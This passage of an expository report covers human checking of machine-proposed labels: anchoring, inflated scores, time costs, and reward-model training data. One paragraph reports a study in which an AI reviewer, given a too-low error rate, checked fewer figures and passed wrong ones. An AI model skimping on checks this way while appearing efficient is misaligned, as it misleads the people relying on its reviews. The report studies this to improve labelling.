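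These shifts don't prove that the labels got worse. Unassisted workers often disagreed about the themes, so their majority vote is a weak gold standard, and the model may have suggested some themes that people had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a sentence reveals about its speaker, a model marked the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. For most of the project's categories, the routine human labels were over 90% precise but often included only about half of the cases that an expert later accepted. The expert mainly reviewed items on which people and the model disagreed, so people probably missed a smaller share of cases in the whole collection.

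### How suggestions inflate a model's score

Anchoring becomes a more serious problem when people use the assisted labels to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, though its answers were the same in both tests. In the same comparison, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, and GPT-4's score on one theme rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

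Suppose a model labels a test set of 1,000 items with two classes and gets 100 wrong. Checkers see its labels, catch 31% of the wrong ones and never reject a right one. The gold labels then contain 69 of the model's errors. The model scores 96.9% against these labels, although its true accuracy is 90%.

Suppose a better model is right on 93% of the items, including 60 of those 69. Against the faulty gold labels, those 60 answers count as wrong, and its answers to the other nine, where it repeats the first model's errors, count as right. It therefore scores 87.9%, nine points below the first model. If the project then picks the first model to label more data, that model's errors also enter the next training set.

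Using a different model for the suggestions may not solve this. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) much better than either model's labels matched those of the unassisted workers, so labels made with GPT-4's help would probably favour Llama too.

The measured benefit of assistance can be inflated for a similar reason. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a classifier that was wrong on 30% of them. Its help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against labels from the public collection used to train the classifier. A panel of three radiology doctors then independently graded the same X-rays and found 23 too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

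Most of the original gain came from the borderline images, where the classifier steered students towards the collection's labels. It is unclear whether those labels or the panel's are closer to the truth, because the panel's members often disagreed before their discussion. The choice of labels also changed how good the students seemed at catching errors. They rejected 48% of the classifier's wrong answers as judged by the collection's labels, and 65% as judged by the panel's labels on the clearer images.

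### Why the suggestions saved no time

In the New York experiment, people took longer with suggestions than without. They averaged 54 seconds per quote with no suggestions, 66 with highlighted answers, 78 or 79 with a list of GPT-4's labels, and 91 with a list of Llama's. On a second set of quotes, from Boston, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds.

Some of this increase comes from the study's design. Only the assisted groups had to answer an extra question for each quote, on whether the suggestions were helpful and accurate. This question could account for the 12 extra seconds with highlighted answers, and the highlighting may even have saved a little time. The question probably doesn't account for all of the 24 extra seconds with a list, since it had only three possible answers.

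Other projects found checking much faster than labelling from scratch, but their tasks were different. A suggestion saves time when it replaces the slow part of the work, such as drawing a box or finding one class among a thousand. Here the slow part was reading a quote of nearly 600 characters and considering seven groups of themes. People still had to do both, and they also had to read the suggestions.

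Careless checking can also make a project look fast. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyses this with a model in which the chance of finding an error after V minutes of checking is

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A checker who weighs the cost of more checking against the cost of a missed error will stop sooner if they think errors are rare. In this model, a checker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, and still checks a little, saves about 2.3κ minutes per item and misses ten times as many errors. With κ at five minutes, the clock shows about 12 minutes saved. Once someone has to deal with the extra errors, the total loss is 33.5 minutes.

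Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none before. If a timing study does not count missed errors, its readers cannot distinguish such a reviewer from an efficient one.

The results from the emissions tables suggest a limit to this theory. Workers averaged 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. If the formula held, they would need about 3.7 minutes per table to catch the rule error 82% of the time. But a person who has misunderstood the rule may never find the error. Catching it would then take better training or a different checker, because more time helps with inattention but not with a gap in knowledge.

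### Does an explanation help?

Wang and colleagues, whose verifier model chooses labels for people to review, tested whether crowd workers judge a label more easily when it comes with reasons. Some workers saw no model output, some saw a language model's label, and some saw the label with the model's explanation. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was to identify the stance of a text.

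According to Megagon Labs, people were most accurate on the sentence task when they saw both the label and the explanation. On the stance task, the differences were not significant. More help made people more accurate when the model was right, but when it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, even with the explanation. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* reports a similar problem among workers judging whether statements were true. Wrong labels misled them, and model output in general made them rate statements as more truthful than they were.

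This matters particularly for selective verification, because a good selection rule picks items on which the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose that showing the label raises annotators' accuracy by 5 points when the label is right and lowers it by 20 points when the label is wrong. If 10% of randomly chosen items have wrong labels, showing the labels raises average accuracy on those items by 2.5 points. In the running example, 30% of the selected items have wrong labels, so showing the labels lowers average accuracy by 2.5 points. It could therefore make sense to show labels in a random audit for speed but hide them for the most suspicious items, or to do the reverse if the audit has to be accurate.

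### Experiments with experts

Expertise helps, but studies differ on how much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, randomly assigned to be right for some trainees and wrong for others.

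| Trainees | Right decisions with a right estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10 people) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10 people) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Participants chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening. In the cancer cases, the early-stage trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Each group had ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Every group saw estimates, so the study can't show separately how much right estimates helped and how much wrong ones hurt.

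An earlier study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues found far less protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that wrong suggestions lowered the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The two results may differ because some errors are easier to notice. The wrong risk estimates shown to the trainees were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the written cases already described what was on the scan. Dratsch and colleagues used real mammograms, and their readers first saw ten correct suggestions, which may have built trust. The three correct values at the start of the emissions task had no such effect, but that was a different task and it began with fewer correct values.

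*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how detection varied with the size of the error. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

The annotators had relevant experience and had already judged the videos themselves, but they caught only 44% of the planted errors. An error counted as caught if the annotator gave the score one of the two lowest marks for agreement. The rate was 29% when the planted score was two points off, 41% for three points and 55% for four. Annotators caught overly positive scores (51%) more often than overly negative ones (40%). They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right.

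### The running example with a weaker checker

In the running example, 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The selection rule sends 2,000 labels to the checker, and 600 of those are wrong. Suppose the errors are like the rule error in the emissions tables, so the checker catches 31% of them instead of 80%, and still rejects 5% of the right labels.

| Checks | Still wrong if the checker catches 80% | Still wrong if the checker catches 31% |
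|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (10.0%) | 1,000 (10.0%) |
| 2,000 at random | 930 (9.3%) | 1,028 (10.3%) |
| 2,000 selected | 590 (5.9%) | 884 (8.8%) |
| All 10,000 | 650 (6.5%) | 1,140 (11.4%) |

On the selected labels, the checker now fixes 186 errors and spoils 70 correct labels. At these rates, checking improves a batch only if more than 0.05/(0.31 + 0.05), or 14%, of its labels are wrong. Only 10% of all the labels are wrong, so checking all of them, or a random sample, makes the dataset worse.

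The effect on self-training is larger. People catch 19% of all wrong labels in each round (0.6 × 0.31), down from 48%. This raises the long-run error in the recurrence for repeated training from 8.6% to 14.3%, even without counting the labels that the checker spoils.

The raters of the teaching videos caught more errors (44%) but also raised more false alarms (10%). At those rates, checking the selected labels would leave 876 errors, almost the same number as with the weaker checker.

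### Hiding the label first

The most direct way to protect against anchoring is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. *WhoSaidIt* does this, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. In the knee experiment, the students' first answers were 60.4% accurate, the same as in a separate session without AI, so the suggestions that followed did not affect them. Seeing the classifier's answer then led students to correct 184 wrong decisions and abandon 59 right ones, judged by the collection's labels.

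The teaching-video raters also gave their own ratings before seeing the AI's scores, and mostly kept them. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, so the false scores misled them in at most about a fifth of cases. Where the AI's score was about right, they changed 17%, which limited how much it could help them. In one video about cell division, the AI pointed out a factual error that all 12 raters had missed on their own.

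Answering before seeing the machine's label takes at least as long as labelling from scratch, so it removes the main advantage of verification. A project can instead measure anchoring by hiding the label on a random subset of items. If people agree with the machine on 90% of 300 hidden labels and 97% of 300 shown ones, showing the label raises agreement by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11. An expert then has to check some of the disagreements to find out whether the extra agreement is an improvement.

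### Showing two labels that conflict

A person who sees two different labels cannot simply accept what is on the screen. Yi's transcription of the directory of doctors uses this idea but had no comparison group that saw only one label. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing alternative labels or the model's confidence to reduce anchoring, but did not test either.

The method also doesn't help catch errors that both models share. If the second label is a random wrong one, it may make a wrong machine label look better by comparison. A fair test would use the same items with one label, two labels and no label, and count missed errors and false alarms separately.

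### Planting known errors

A project can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its checkers catch, and it needs no new gold labels to do so. The measurement is informative only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. A project that planted misspelt numbers in the emissions tables would conclude that its checkers catch 82% of errors, when they might catch only 31% of the errors its model makes.

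Good planted errors are hard to make. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34, for example because the experts had no clear consensus or the question could not be answered from the video alone. A better source is a set of real machine errors that experts have already found, such as the 50 in the 500-item sample from the PAC labelling example. If a checker sees those 50 and catches 31%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points. That is precise enough to tell a weak checker from one who catches 80%, but not to rank two similar checkers. The project must also remove the planted errors afterwards.

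Planting might also make people more alert, but neither of these experiments tested that. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest that future work study tasks that include manipulated items throughout and adapt to the results.

### Separating rejection from repair

Beck, Eckman and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the labels and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a label doesn't create extra work for the person judging it. Their experiment tested only the judging step. Workers who did not have to enter a value caught more errors but also rejected more correct labels.

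The second half should make those false alarms less harmful. In the running example, a correct label that is rejected becomes a wrong one. If someone who is right 95% of the time instead labels the rejected items from scratch, most false alarms take extra time but cause no error. With a checker who catches 31%, the selected batch would end with 827 errors instead of 884, and 256 items would need labeling from scratch. Checking all 10,000 labels would leave 728 errors instead of 1,140. The second person should not see the rejected label, because seeing it could bring back anchoring.

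Another possibility is to make acceptance take as much effort as rejection, as *Project Kaleidoscope* does, but this gives up some of the speed.

### Using several checkers

Whether more checkers help depends on how the project combines their answers. The table assumes that each checker independently catches 31% of wrong labels and rejects 5% of right ones. The second-to-last column shows how many errors remain in the running example if rejected labels are changed automatically. The last column shows how many remain if another person, who is right 95% of the time, labels those items from scratch instead.

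| Reject a label if | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Errors left, automatic change | Errors left, new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker rejects it | 31% | 5% | 884 | 827 |
| Two of three reject it | 23% | 0.7% | 873 | 870 |
| Any of three rejects it | 67% | 14% | 797 | 627 |

Majority voting works well only for errors that most checkers catch. When most checkers miss a kind of error, they outvote the person who notices it, so a majority vote catches fewer of these errors than a single checker does. For these errors, it is better to look more closely at any label that even one checker rejects, though this requires 6,000 checks and about 600 new labels.

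Real checkers are not independent when they all see the same suggestion. In the New York experiment, a majority of five people still chose 81% to 87% of GPT-4's labels, and all five agreed with GPT-4 far more often when they saw its suggestions than when they did not. Their higher agreement with one another would look like better quality on the usual measures, although part of it came from the shared suggestion. A second checker who does not see the machine's label, or who has expert knowledge the first lacks, is therefore likely to add more than several similar people who all see that label.

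## Records of large labelling projects

In most experiments with annotators, people check a few dozen items that researchers have prepared. Projects that build large datasets employ people to check labels for much longer, and the mistakes are ones the projects' models happen to make. The practice is about a decade old. For LSUN, a 2015 collection of photographs, people labelled samples and a classifier extended their answers to the rest. For Google's Open Images, first released in 2016, people verified labels that a classifier had proposed. Some later projects also recorded how long the work took and how good the labels were.

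### Amazon's voice assistant

The fullest record is the Alexa study by Weber and colleagues, in which verifying and repairing labels took 43% as long as labelling from scratch. They also measured how this affected the labels and the models trained on them.

A label for a spoken request consists of the intent, which is what the user wants, and the slots, which are the details. For "Where is MCO?", an annotator marks "MCO" as an airport code and gives "city" as the intent. For each of 400,000 German requests, one professional annotator wrote the label from scratch, seeing only the guidelines. Another saw the guidelines and the machine label, and accepted or rejected the label. Requests with rejected labels went to someone who labelled them from scratch. This produced two training sets with the same requests but separately produced labels.

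The checkers accepted 97% of the machine labels, so they rejected at most about 3% of the correct ones, below the 5% in the running example. The acceptance rate does not measure how many wrong labels they accepted.

Amazon had specialists assess a sample of verified labels and labels made from scratch, with three specialists agreeing on each. The verified labels had 66% fewer errors, with 80% fewer wrong intents and 50% fewer wrong slots. But the sample contained only requests for which the checker had accepted the machine label. These requests are probably easier to label, and the sample leaves out those that someone had to label from scratch even in the verified set.

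Because the checkers rejected so few labels, this flaw may not matter much. Suppose people who label from scratch get 6% of the accepted requests wrong and 20% of the rejected ones. The set labelled from scratch would then have an overall error rate of 6.4%. The verified set has an error rate of 2.0% on the accepted requests and would have 20% on the rejected ones, or 2.6% overall, which is still 60% lower. A more serious concern is that the specialists could also see the labels they were judging. If they tended to accept plausible answers, they may have missed some of the same errors as the checkers.

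The trained models provide a more independent test. Each of the 100,000 test requests had to receive identical labels from three annotators. When trained on the verified labels, an older type of classifier made 3.9% fewer intent errors, and BERT, a small language model, made 14.2% fewer. With slot errors included, the reductions were 2.6% and 8.8%.

Weber and colleagues think consistency explains part of the gain. The labels for a given word varied slightly less in the verified set, perhaps because the machine label anchored checkers to one of several valid readings. This can help a model by reducing contradictory training examples, but the same anchoring could also make checkers choose a wrong reading more consistently.

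A person checked every machine label in this study, so it did not test a rule for choosing which labels to check. The project selected only the requests that people labelled from scratch, which were the rejected 3% and 30,000 extra requests. To find the extra requests, a classifier searched millions of unlabelled requests for those relevant to each area of use, and the project took the ones with the lowest model confidence.

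With the extra requests included, the older classifier's advantage in intent errors grew from 3.9% to 24.6%. According to the paper, both training sets received the extra requests, so it is unclear why the gap widened so much. The study evaluated only one model update, so it cannot show whether missed errors build up over many rounds in which each model learns from the previous model's checked labels.

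### SAM 2: carrying a mask through a video

Labelling a moving object is much slower than labelling a sentence, because the object needs a mask, an outline accurate to the pixel, in every frame. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, describe how Meta did this for 50,900 videos while developing a model that tracks objects. The work had three phases:

1. Annotators outlined the object separately in every frame, six frames per second, with a brush, an eraser and an earlier model for single images.
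2. Annotators outlined the object in the first frame, and an early version of SAM 2 carried the mask forward. Where the mask went wrong, they redrew it and had the model carry the corrected mask on from there, until the whole track was right.
3. The full version of SAM 2 also remembered the object from earlier frames, so a click or two usually replaced the redrawing.

Meta retrained the model on the new labels twice during the second phase and five times during the third. A controlled experiment compared the three methods. The last column shows how many masks overlapped closely with those from the first method.

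| Phase | Time per frame | Frames edited | Close match to first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 seconds | 100% | – |
| 2 | 7.4 seconds | 23% | 86% |
| 3 | 4.5 seconds | 19% | 89% |

The average video lasts 14 seconds, or 84 frames, so following one object through it takes about 53 minutes with the first phase's method, 10 with the second's and 6 with the third's. This is much faster than checking each frame independently, because one correction also repairs the frames that follow. In the third phase, annotators edited fewer frames and needed fewer clicks on each. Total clicks fell to about 11% of the first phase's and time to 12%, so looking over the unedited frames seems to have added little time.

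Agreement with the first phase was 100% for large objects but only 73% for small ones. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between people, but there is no figure for how closely two annotators agree when both work frame by frame.

A separate group of people judged each finished track as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and unsatisfactory ones went back for repair. This group also checked tracks that SAM 2 had generated automatically from a grid of points on the first frame. Those judged satisfactory went straight into the dataset and make up 451,700 of its 642,600 tracks.

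These automatic tracks took little labour to produce but improved the model very little. Adding the third-phase labels raised its score on Meta's validation videos from 58.8 to 62.5, and then adding the automatic tracks raised it only to 63.2. This may be partly because the automatic tracks were added last, when further data of any kind helps less. But a proposal that passes the check unchanged is also one the model already got right. Hu and colleagues similarly found that "yes" answers alone hardly improved a classifier of photographs.

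### SAM 3: separate questions for separate errors

The next version of the model finds every object that matches a phrase, such as "yellow school bus". A label can now be wrong in two ways, because a mask may be bad or an object may have no mask at all. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a pipeline with a separate check for each. One model proposes phrases for an image and another proposes masks. The rest of the work has three steps:

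1. In mask verification, the checker accepts or rejects each mask. A mask has to fit the phrase and have no holes or other visible faults.
2. In exhaustivity verification, another checker sees the accepted masks and decides whether they cover every matching object. If they do, the label is finished.
3. In correction, an annotator adds the missing masks, and removes or edits others where necessary.

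Each checker does only one kind of verification and never has to repair what they reject. Beck, Eckman and colleagues recommended this separation after their experiment with emissions tables. Checkers can also discard a phrase that nobody could outline, such as "it", or say that they are still unsure after looking a phrase up.

Meta timed four ways of labelling the same pairs of images and phrases about food and drink, a subject it had not trained the models on. To calculate the average time, it assumed that 88.5% of the phrases name something absent from the image, as in its main dataset. Meta uses such phrases to teach the model when to find nothing.

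| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 236 seconds | 71 seconds | 90 seconds |
| One person corrects the proposed masks | 205 seconds | 70 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Three steps, all done by people | 207 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Models verify, people correct | 152 seconds | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |

Proposing masks alone reduced labelling time by only 4%. Splitting the work into three steps saved much more time, but only when the object was absent and a quick answer could complete the task. When the object was present, the three steps took as long as correcting everything at once.

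Letting models do the verification more than halved the time, from 50 to 23 seconds. About three-quarters of that saving also came from phrases that named absent objects. If only half the phrases named absent objects, the average time would fall from 118.5 to 79 seconds, a speed-up of 1.5 times instead of 2.2. Carion and colleagues conclude that all four methods give labels of similar quality, but they infer this from separate tests of the verifying models and did not directly compare the four sets of labels.

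Machine proposals made video labelling slower for SAM 3. When people did all the steps, labelling a phrase took 3,221 seconds with proposals, compared with 2,307 seconds from scratch. Annotators produced 9% more object tracks with proposals, which Meta attributes to the proposals drawing their attention to objects they would have overlooked. The comparison only counts tracks, so some of the extra ones could be wrong proposals that the checkers let through. SAM 2's large savings are consistent with this result because they were measured against frame-by-frame work, while people labelling from scratch for SAM 3 probably already had a tool that carried masks forward.

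### When models take over the checks

In the first phase, people checked all the proposals, which covered 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. To replace human checkers, Meta then trained the language model Llama 3.2 on their answers and on the finished masks from the correction step. Meta calls the resulting models AI verifiers. Each is given the image with the proposed masks or boxes drawn on it and answers a multiple-choice question, much as a person does. The next phase used these verifiers and added 122 million pairs.

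To compare human and AI verifiers, Meta took items that several people had checked, set aside one person's answer, and treated the majority of the other answers as correct. The table shows how often that person and the AI verifier each matched the majority.

| Task | Person | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mask verification | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Exhaustivity verification | 81.8% | 81.1% |

By this measure the AI verifiers are about as good as a single person, but neither is very reliable. A quarter of the individual answers about masks differed from the majority answer, though some of these may have been only one step away on the rating scale.

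The test also can't detect mistakes that most people share, like the rule error in the emissions tables. A model trained on people's answers would learn to accept the same mistakes, and a test against the majority would count them as correct. A model can even score higher than individual people on this test, because it averages out their separate slips but keeps the mistakes they share.

On a new subject, the model that judges masks usually matched people from the start, but the model that looks for missing objects was usually worse than people until it had learned from thousands of human answers on that subject. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models that check clinical notes. These models can verify what a note contains but miss what it leaves out.

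People still corrected the image labels that failed verification, supplied the answers for new subjects and verified all the video labels. But Meta also generated a synthetic training set of 1.7 billion image–phrase pairs without human checks or corrections.

An experiment with food and drink compared automatically generated masks with masks that people had checked and corrected. Unverified masks improved the model a little. Masks checked only by AI verifiers worked almost as well as the human-checked ones, and caught up as the amount of data grew. This held when half of the training data came from Meta's high-quality general dataset. Without that half, the purely automatic labels did clearly worse, mainly because nobody had added the missing objects.

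*iWorld-Bench* (2026), a test of models that simulate interactive worlds, used models to decide which labels people should check. GPT-4o labelled 330,000 video clips, and three models from other companies judged each label. People checked the 18.6% of labels that the three models did not unanimously approve. Any error that all three models missed would remain among the other 268,620 labels. If 1% of those labels are wrong, about 2,700 errors remain.

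### Labels the machine never proposed

A checker who only judges proposed labels can remove wrong ones but cannot add missing ones. In SAM 3's exhaustivity step, a person therefore searches the image for anything left unlabelled. This is possible for one photograph, but not for a huge collection in which the missing label could be anywhere.

*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for missing matches in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs used to test whether models can match captions to photographs. COCO counts each caption as correct for only one photograph, although "A man taking a swing at a tennis ball" fits many. Finding every match for 1,333 captions and 1,261 photographs would have meant checking about 40 million pairs. Instead, five models each proposed their five best matches for every caption and photograph, and crowd workers judged the proposals.

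The workers approved about half of the 43,200 pairs they saw. With these additions, each caption had an average of 8.5 matching photographs instead of one, and each photograph had an average of 17.9 matching captions instead of five. To catch careless workers, the researchers put one known match and one random pair into every batch of 20. They rejected about 800 of the 2,969 submitted batches.

The workers' answers on lower-ranked proposals show that many matches must still be missing. Workers approved 61% to 69% of the fifth-best proposals, depending on the model, counting those they considered only partly right. The sixth-best proposals were probably nearly as good, but no one saw them unless another model had ranked them higher.

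A random audit would hardly help here. If people checked 300 pairs that no model had proposed and found no match, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of matches would be 1%, which is 400,000 of 40 million pairs and many times more than the workers approved. A better audit would concentrate on the proposals just below the cut-off, although it would still miss any match that all five models ranked low.

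Chun and colleagues found that changing the model that proposes labels can also change the ranking of the models under test, so they used five proposers to reduce this bias. Some bias may remain. Among the 25 models they tested on the new labels, two of the proposers came second and third, ahead of BLIP, which had scored far higher on the original labels. However, two other proposers did poorly.

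High acceptance rates can hide the same problem in ordinary labelling work. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that retrains its model after every five images. In one test, people ended up accepting nearly all of the model's proposals unchanged but still had to supply about a fifth of the labels themselves.

For *RSI-Prime* (2026), a model searched records of AI research for decisions, and two people reviewed each of 400 decisions it had found. They confirmed 98.75% as real decisions with appropriate evidence. *RSI-Prime* acknowledges that the audit does not show how many decisions the model overlooked, because the sample contained only decisions it had found.

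### Errors that projects found in 2026

For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a language model read papers about datasets and filled in a record for each. A recheck of 372 values in 31 records found 19 errors (5.1%), all in the provenance field. The program had entered "mixed" by default, although the papers described 15 of the datasets as human and 4 as AI-generated.

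The average error rate of 5.1% is misleading, because this field was wrong in 61% of the records and the rechecked values in the other fields were all correct. Checking the field in five random records would reveal such a common error 99% of the time, and the researchers could then correct it throughout the collection. They also found a record with details from a sentence about a different dataset. A mistake like that can occur in a single record, so a small sample will probably miss it.

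*ATBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents. After rules and language models had filtered the collection, two people reviewed each of the 1,000 cases, and a third settled disagreements. Each of the 497 unsafe cases had three detailed labels, and the reviewers changed 165 of these labels, or about 11%. The rate was 7% for the type of harm and 13% each for the source of the risk and the way the agent failed. These are probably minimum error rates, because the reviewers could see the labels they were judging.

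Other projects try to prevent errors that come from the labelling process itself. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) describes seven annotators who outlined shadows in aerial images. For every batch of 100 images, the project picked one of three models at random to make the proposals, so annotators would not get used to one model's mistakes. Each session also included five images with known masks. At the end, the team compared the human labels with the final model's predictions. The two matched for 65% of the shadows, and annotators usually moved on from these, which left more time for the differences.

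### Missing comparisons and home-made gold labels

In *ShadowTransfer*, the average time per image fell from 4.8 minutes to 75 seconds with model assistance, though some of the gain may reflect practice because the assisted phase came second. Few projects have a comparison group like Amazon's, in which other people label the same items from scratch, so it is usually hard to tell how much the model contributed.

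Some projects estimate the time saved rather than measure it. *TAU-Bench* (2026), a collection of videos of unusual events, reports that people accepted about 60% of the machine's captions and object tracks without repair, and that this reduced the estimated correction work from 197.3 to 79.0 hours. That reduction is also 60%, as it would be if accepting a proposal took no time and repairing one took as long as starting again. The estimate may therefore leave out the time people spent looking at proposals they accepted.

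*Affordance2Action* (2026) reports that reviewers spent 4.5 seconds on each mask of a single object, accepting 77% and correcting 21%, and 10.4 seconds on each mask in images with several objects. It gives only a rough figure of 90 seconds for labelling from scratch. The apparent twentyfold saving in time assumes that this figure is accurate and that reviewers catch as many faults as someone drawing the mask would avoid.

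The accuracy figures often have a similar weakness, because the people who decide which labels are correct have already seen the machine's answer. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers confirmed all 60 labels a GPT-6 model gave to failed plans. The paper correctly calls this confirmation, not independent agreement. The sample is also no larger than Yi's audit of the directories, so it could not rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

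*nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset about difficult driving situations, reports how often experts agreed with the machine labels before correction, and notes that this rate is not the accuracy of the final labels. The experts also removed cases that stayed ambiguous, which avoids forced answers but makes the remaining dataset easier than real driving.

Older gold labels can also be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of 98 reference notes from two existing collections of medical consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and 17 still failed a very strict check after repair.

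Meta labelled its test sets more carefully. For SAM 2, annotators labelled the test videos with the slow frame-by-frame method, so that the new model could not influence the labels. For the most carefully labelled part of the SAM 3 test, three people drew masks for each pair without seeing SAM 3's output. They often disagreed about what a phrase covered. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, two randomly chosen annotators scored 55.5, while the two who agreed most on each item scored 76.2. If the test had only one set of human labels, a model could lose many points for interpreting a phrase in a different but reasonable way.

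An independent comparison can cover just part of the dataset. For *IndoorCrowd* (2026), people corrected machine labels on 9,913 video frames of indoor crowds. They also labelled 620 frames from scratch, which the project used to score the models that made the machine labels. The same frames could show which people in the crowd the checkers miss when they start from a machine label. If labelling a frame from scratch takes four times as long as correcting it, a comparison of that size adds about a quarter to the human work.

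## Case studies: checking the labels used to train language models

Preference labels and step labels, both used to train language models, are often harder to check than a mask on a photograph. A preference label records which of two answers to the same request is better, and a step label records whether one step in a piece of reasoning is right. Models now assign many labels of both kinds, and people check some of them.

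### From a label to a reward

Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores each answer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

For preference labels, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / [1 + e^(score of B − score of A)]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being better. Training raises this probability for whichever answer is labeled as better. If B is wrongly labeled as better, training raises B's score and lowers A's, and the scores of similar answers move with them.

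A preference label does not record why the annotator chose one answer over another, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out. If annotators often prefer a long, fluent answer with a factual mistake to a short correct one, the reward model may learn to favour length and fluency. The language model will then produce longer, more fluent answers, whether or not they are true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the biases towards length and fluency among the common sources of error in preference data.

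A reward model trained on step labels learns to predict the probability that each step is right. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply these probabilities, so a solution with nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.2 scores 0.17. If annotators accept a faulty step, the reward model learns to accept similar steps, and training the language model with that reward model does nothing to discourage them.

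Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing a random 10% lowered the accuracy of one reward model by only 0.9 percentage points, which an ordinary test could easily miss. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, but the scores the faulty reward model gave them kept rising as the number of answers grew.

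Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in score did little damage to the reward model, while reversing those on the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. Close pairs therefore seem the most valuable to check, but they are also the hardest for people to judge.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people check the clear cases first

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million public preference pairs, most of them containing text written by models, and kept 26 million. People fully verified fewer than 500,000. The number may be much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000.

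The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is and what a good answer needs.
2. People judge some of the pairs with the help of these descriptions. They start with objective, uncontroversial pairs, and discard a pair if they can't tell which answer is better.
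3. A reward model trains on labels from language models, and the team tests it on the human labels.
4. For each human-labelled pair, a program fetches similar unverified pairs. It fetches eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, four if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, and one at 0.9.
5. Several language models label the fetched pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

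The human labels show where the reward model is weak and guide the machine labelling there. Models do most of the extra labelling in those areas, so each human judgement influences more labels. But, as in A2LC, a wrong judgement can spread to similar items.

No one checked labels in the second stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The program kept a label if it matched the output of the best reward model so far, and otherwise used the language models to judge the pair. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, was another filter. Liu and colleagues report 86% agreement for the labels the filtering kept and 92% for those it reversed. If human judgement was the standard and the samples were typical, about one in seven of the kept labels was wrong.

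The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

To measure the human contribution, the team varied the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Putting human-labelled examples in the language models' prompts brought a gain of 0.9. Another experiment varied the help that annotators received:

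| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, with the generated descriptions | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 3.2 |

Each row is based on a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three uncurated sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 is therefore too small to show that unaided people improved the data. Most of the benefit appeared when people could use the tools.

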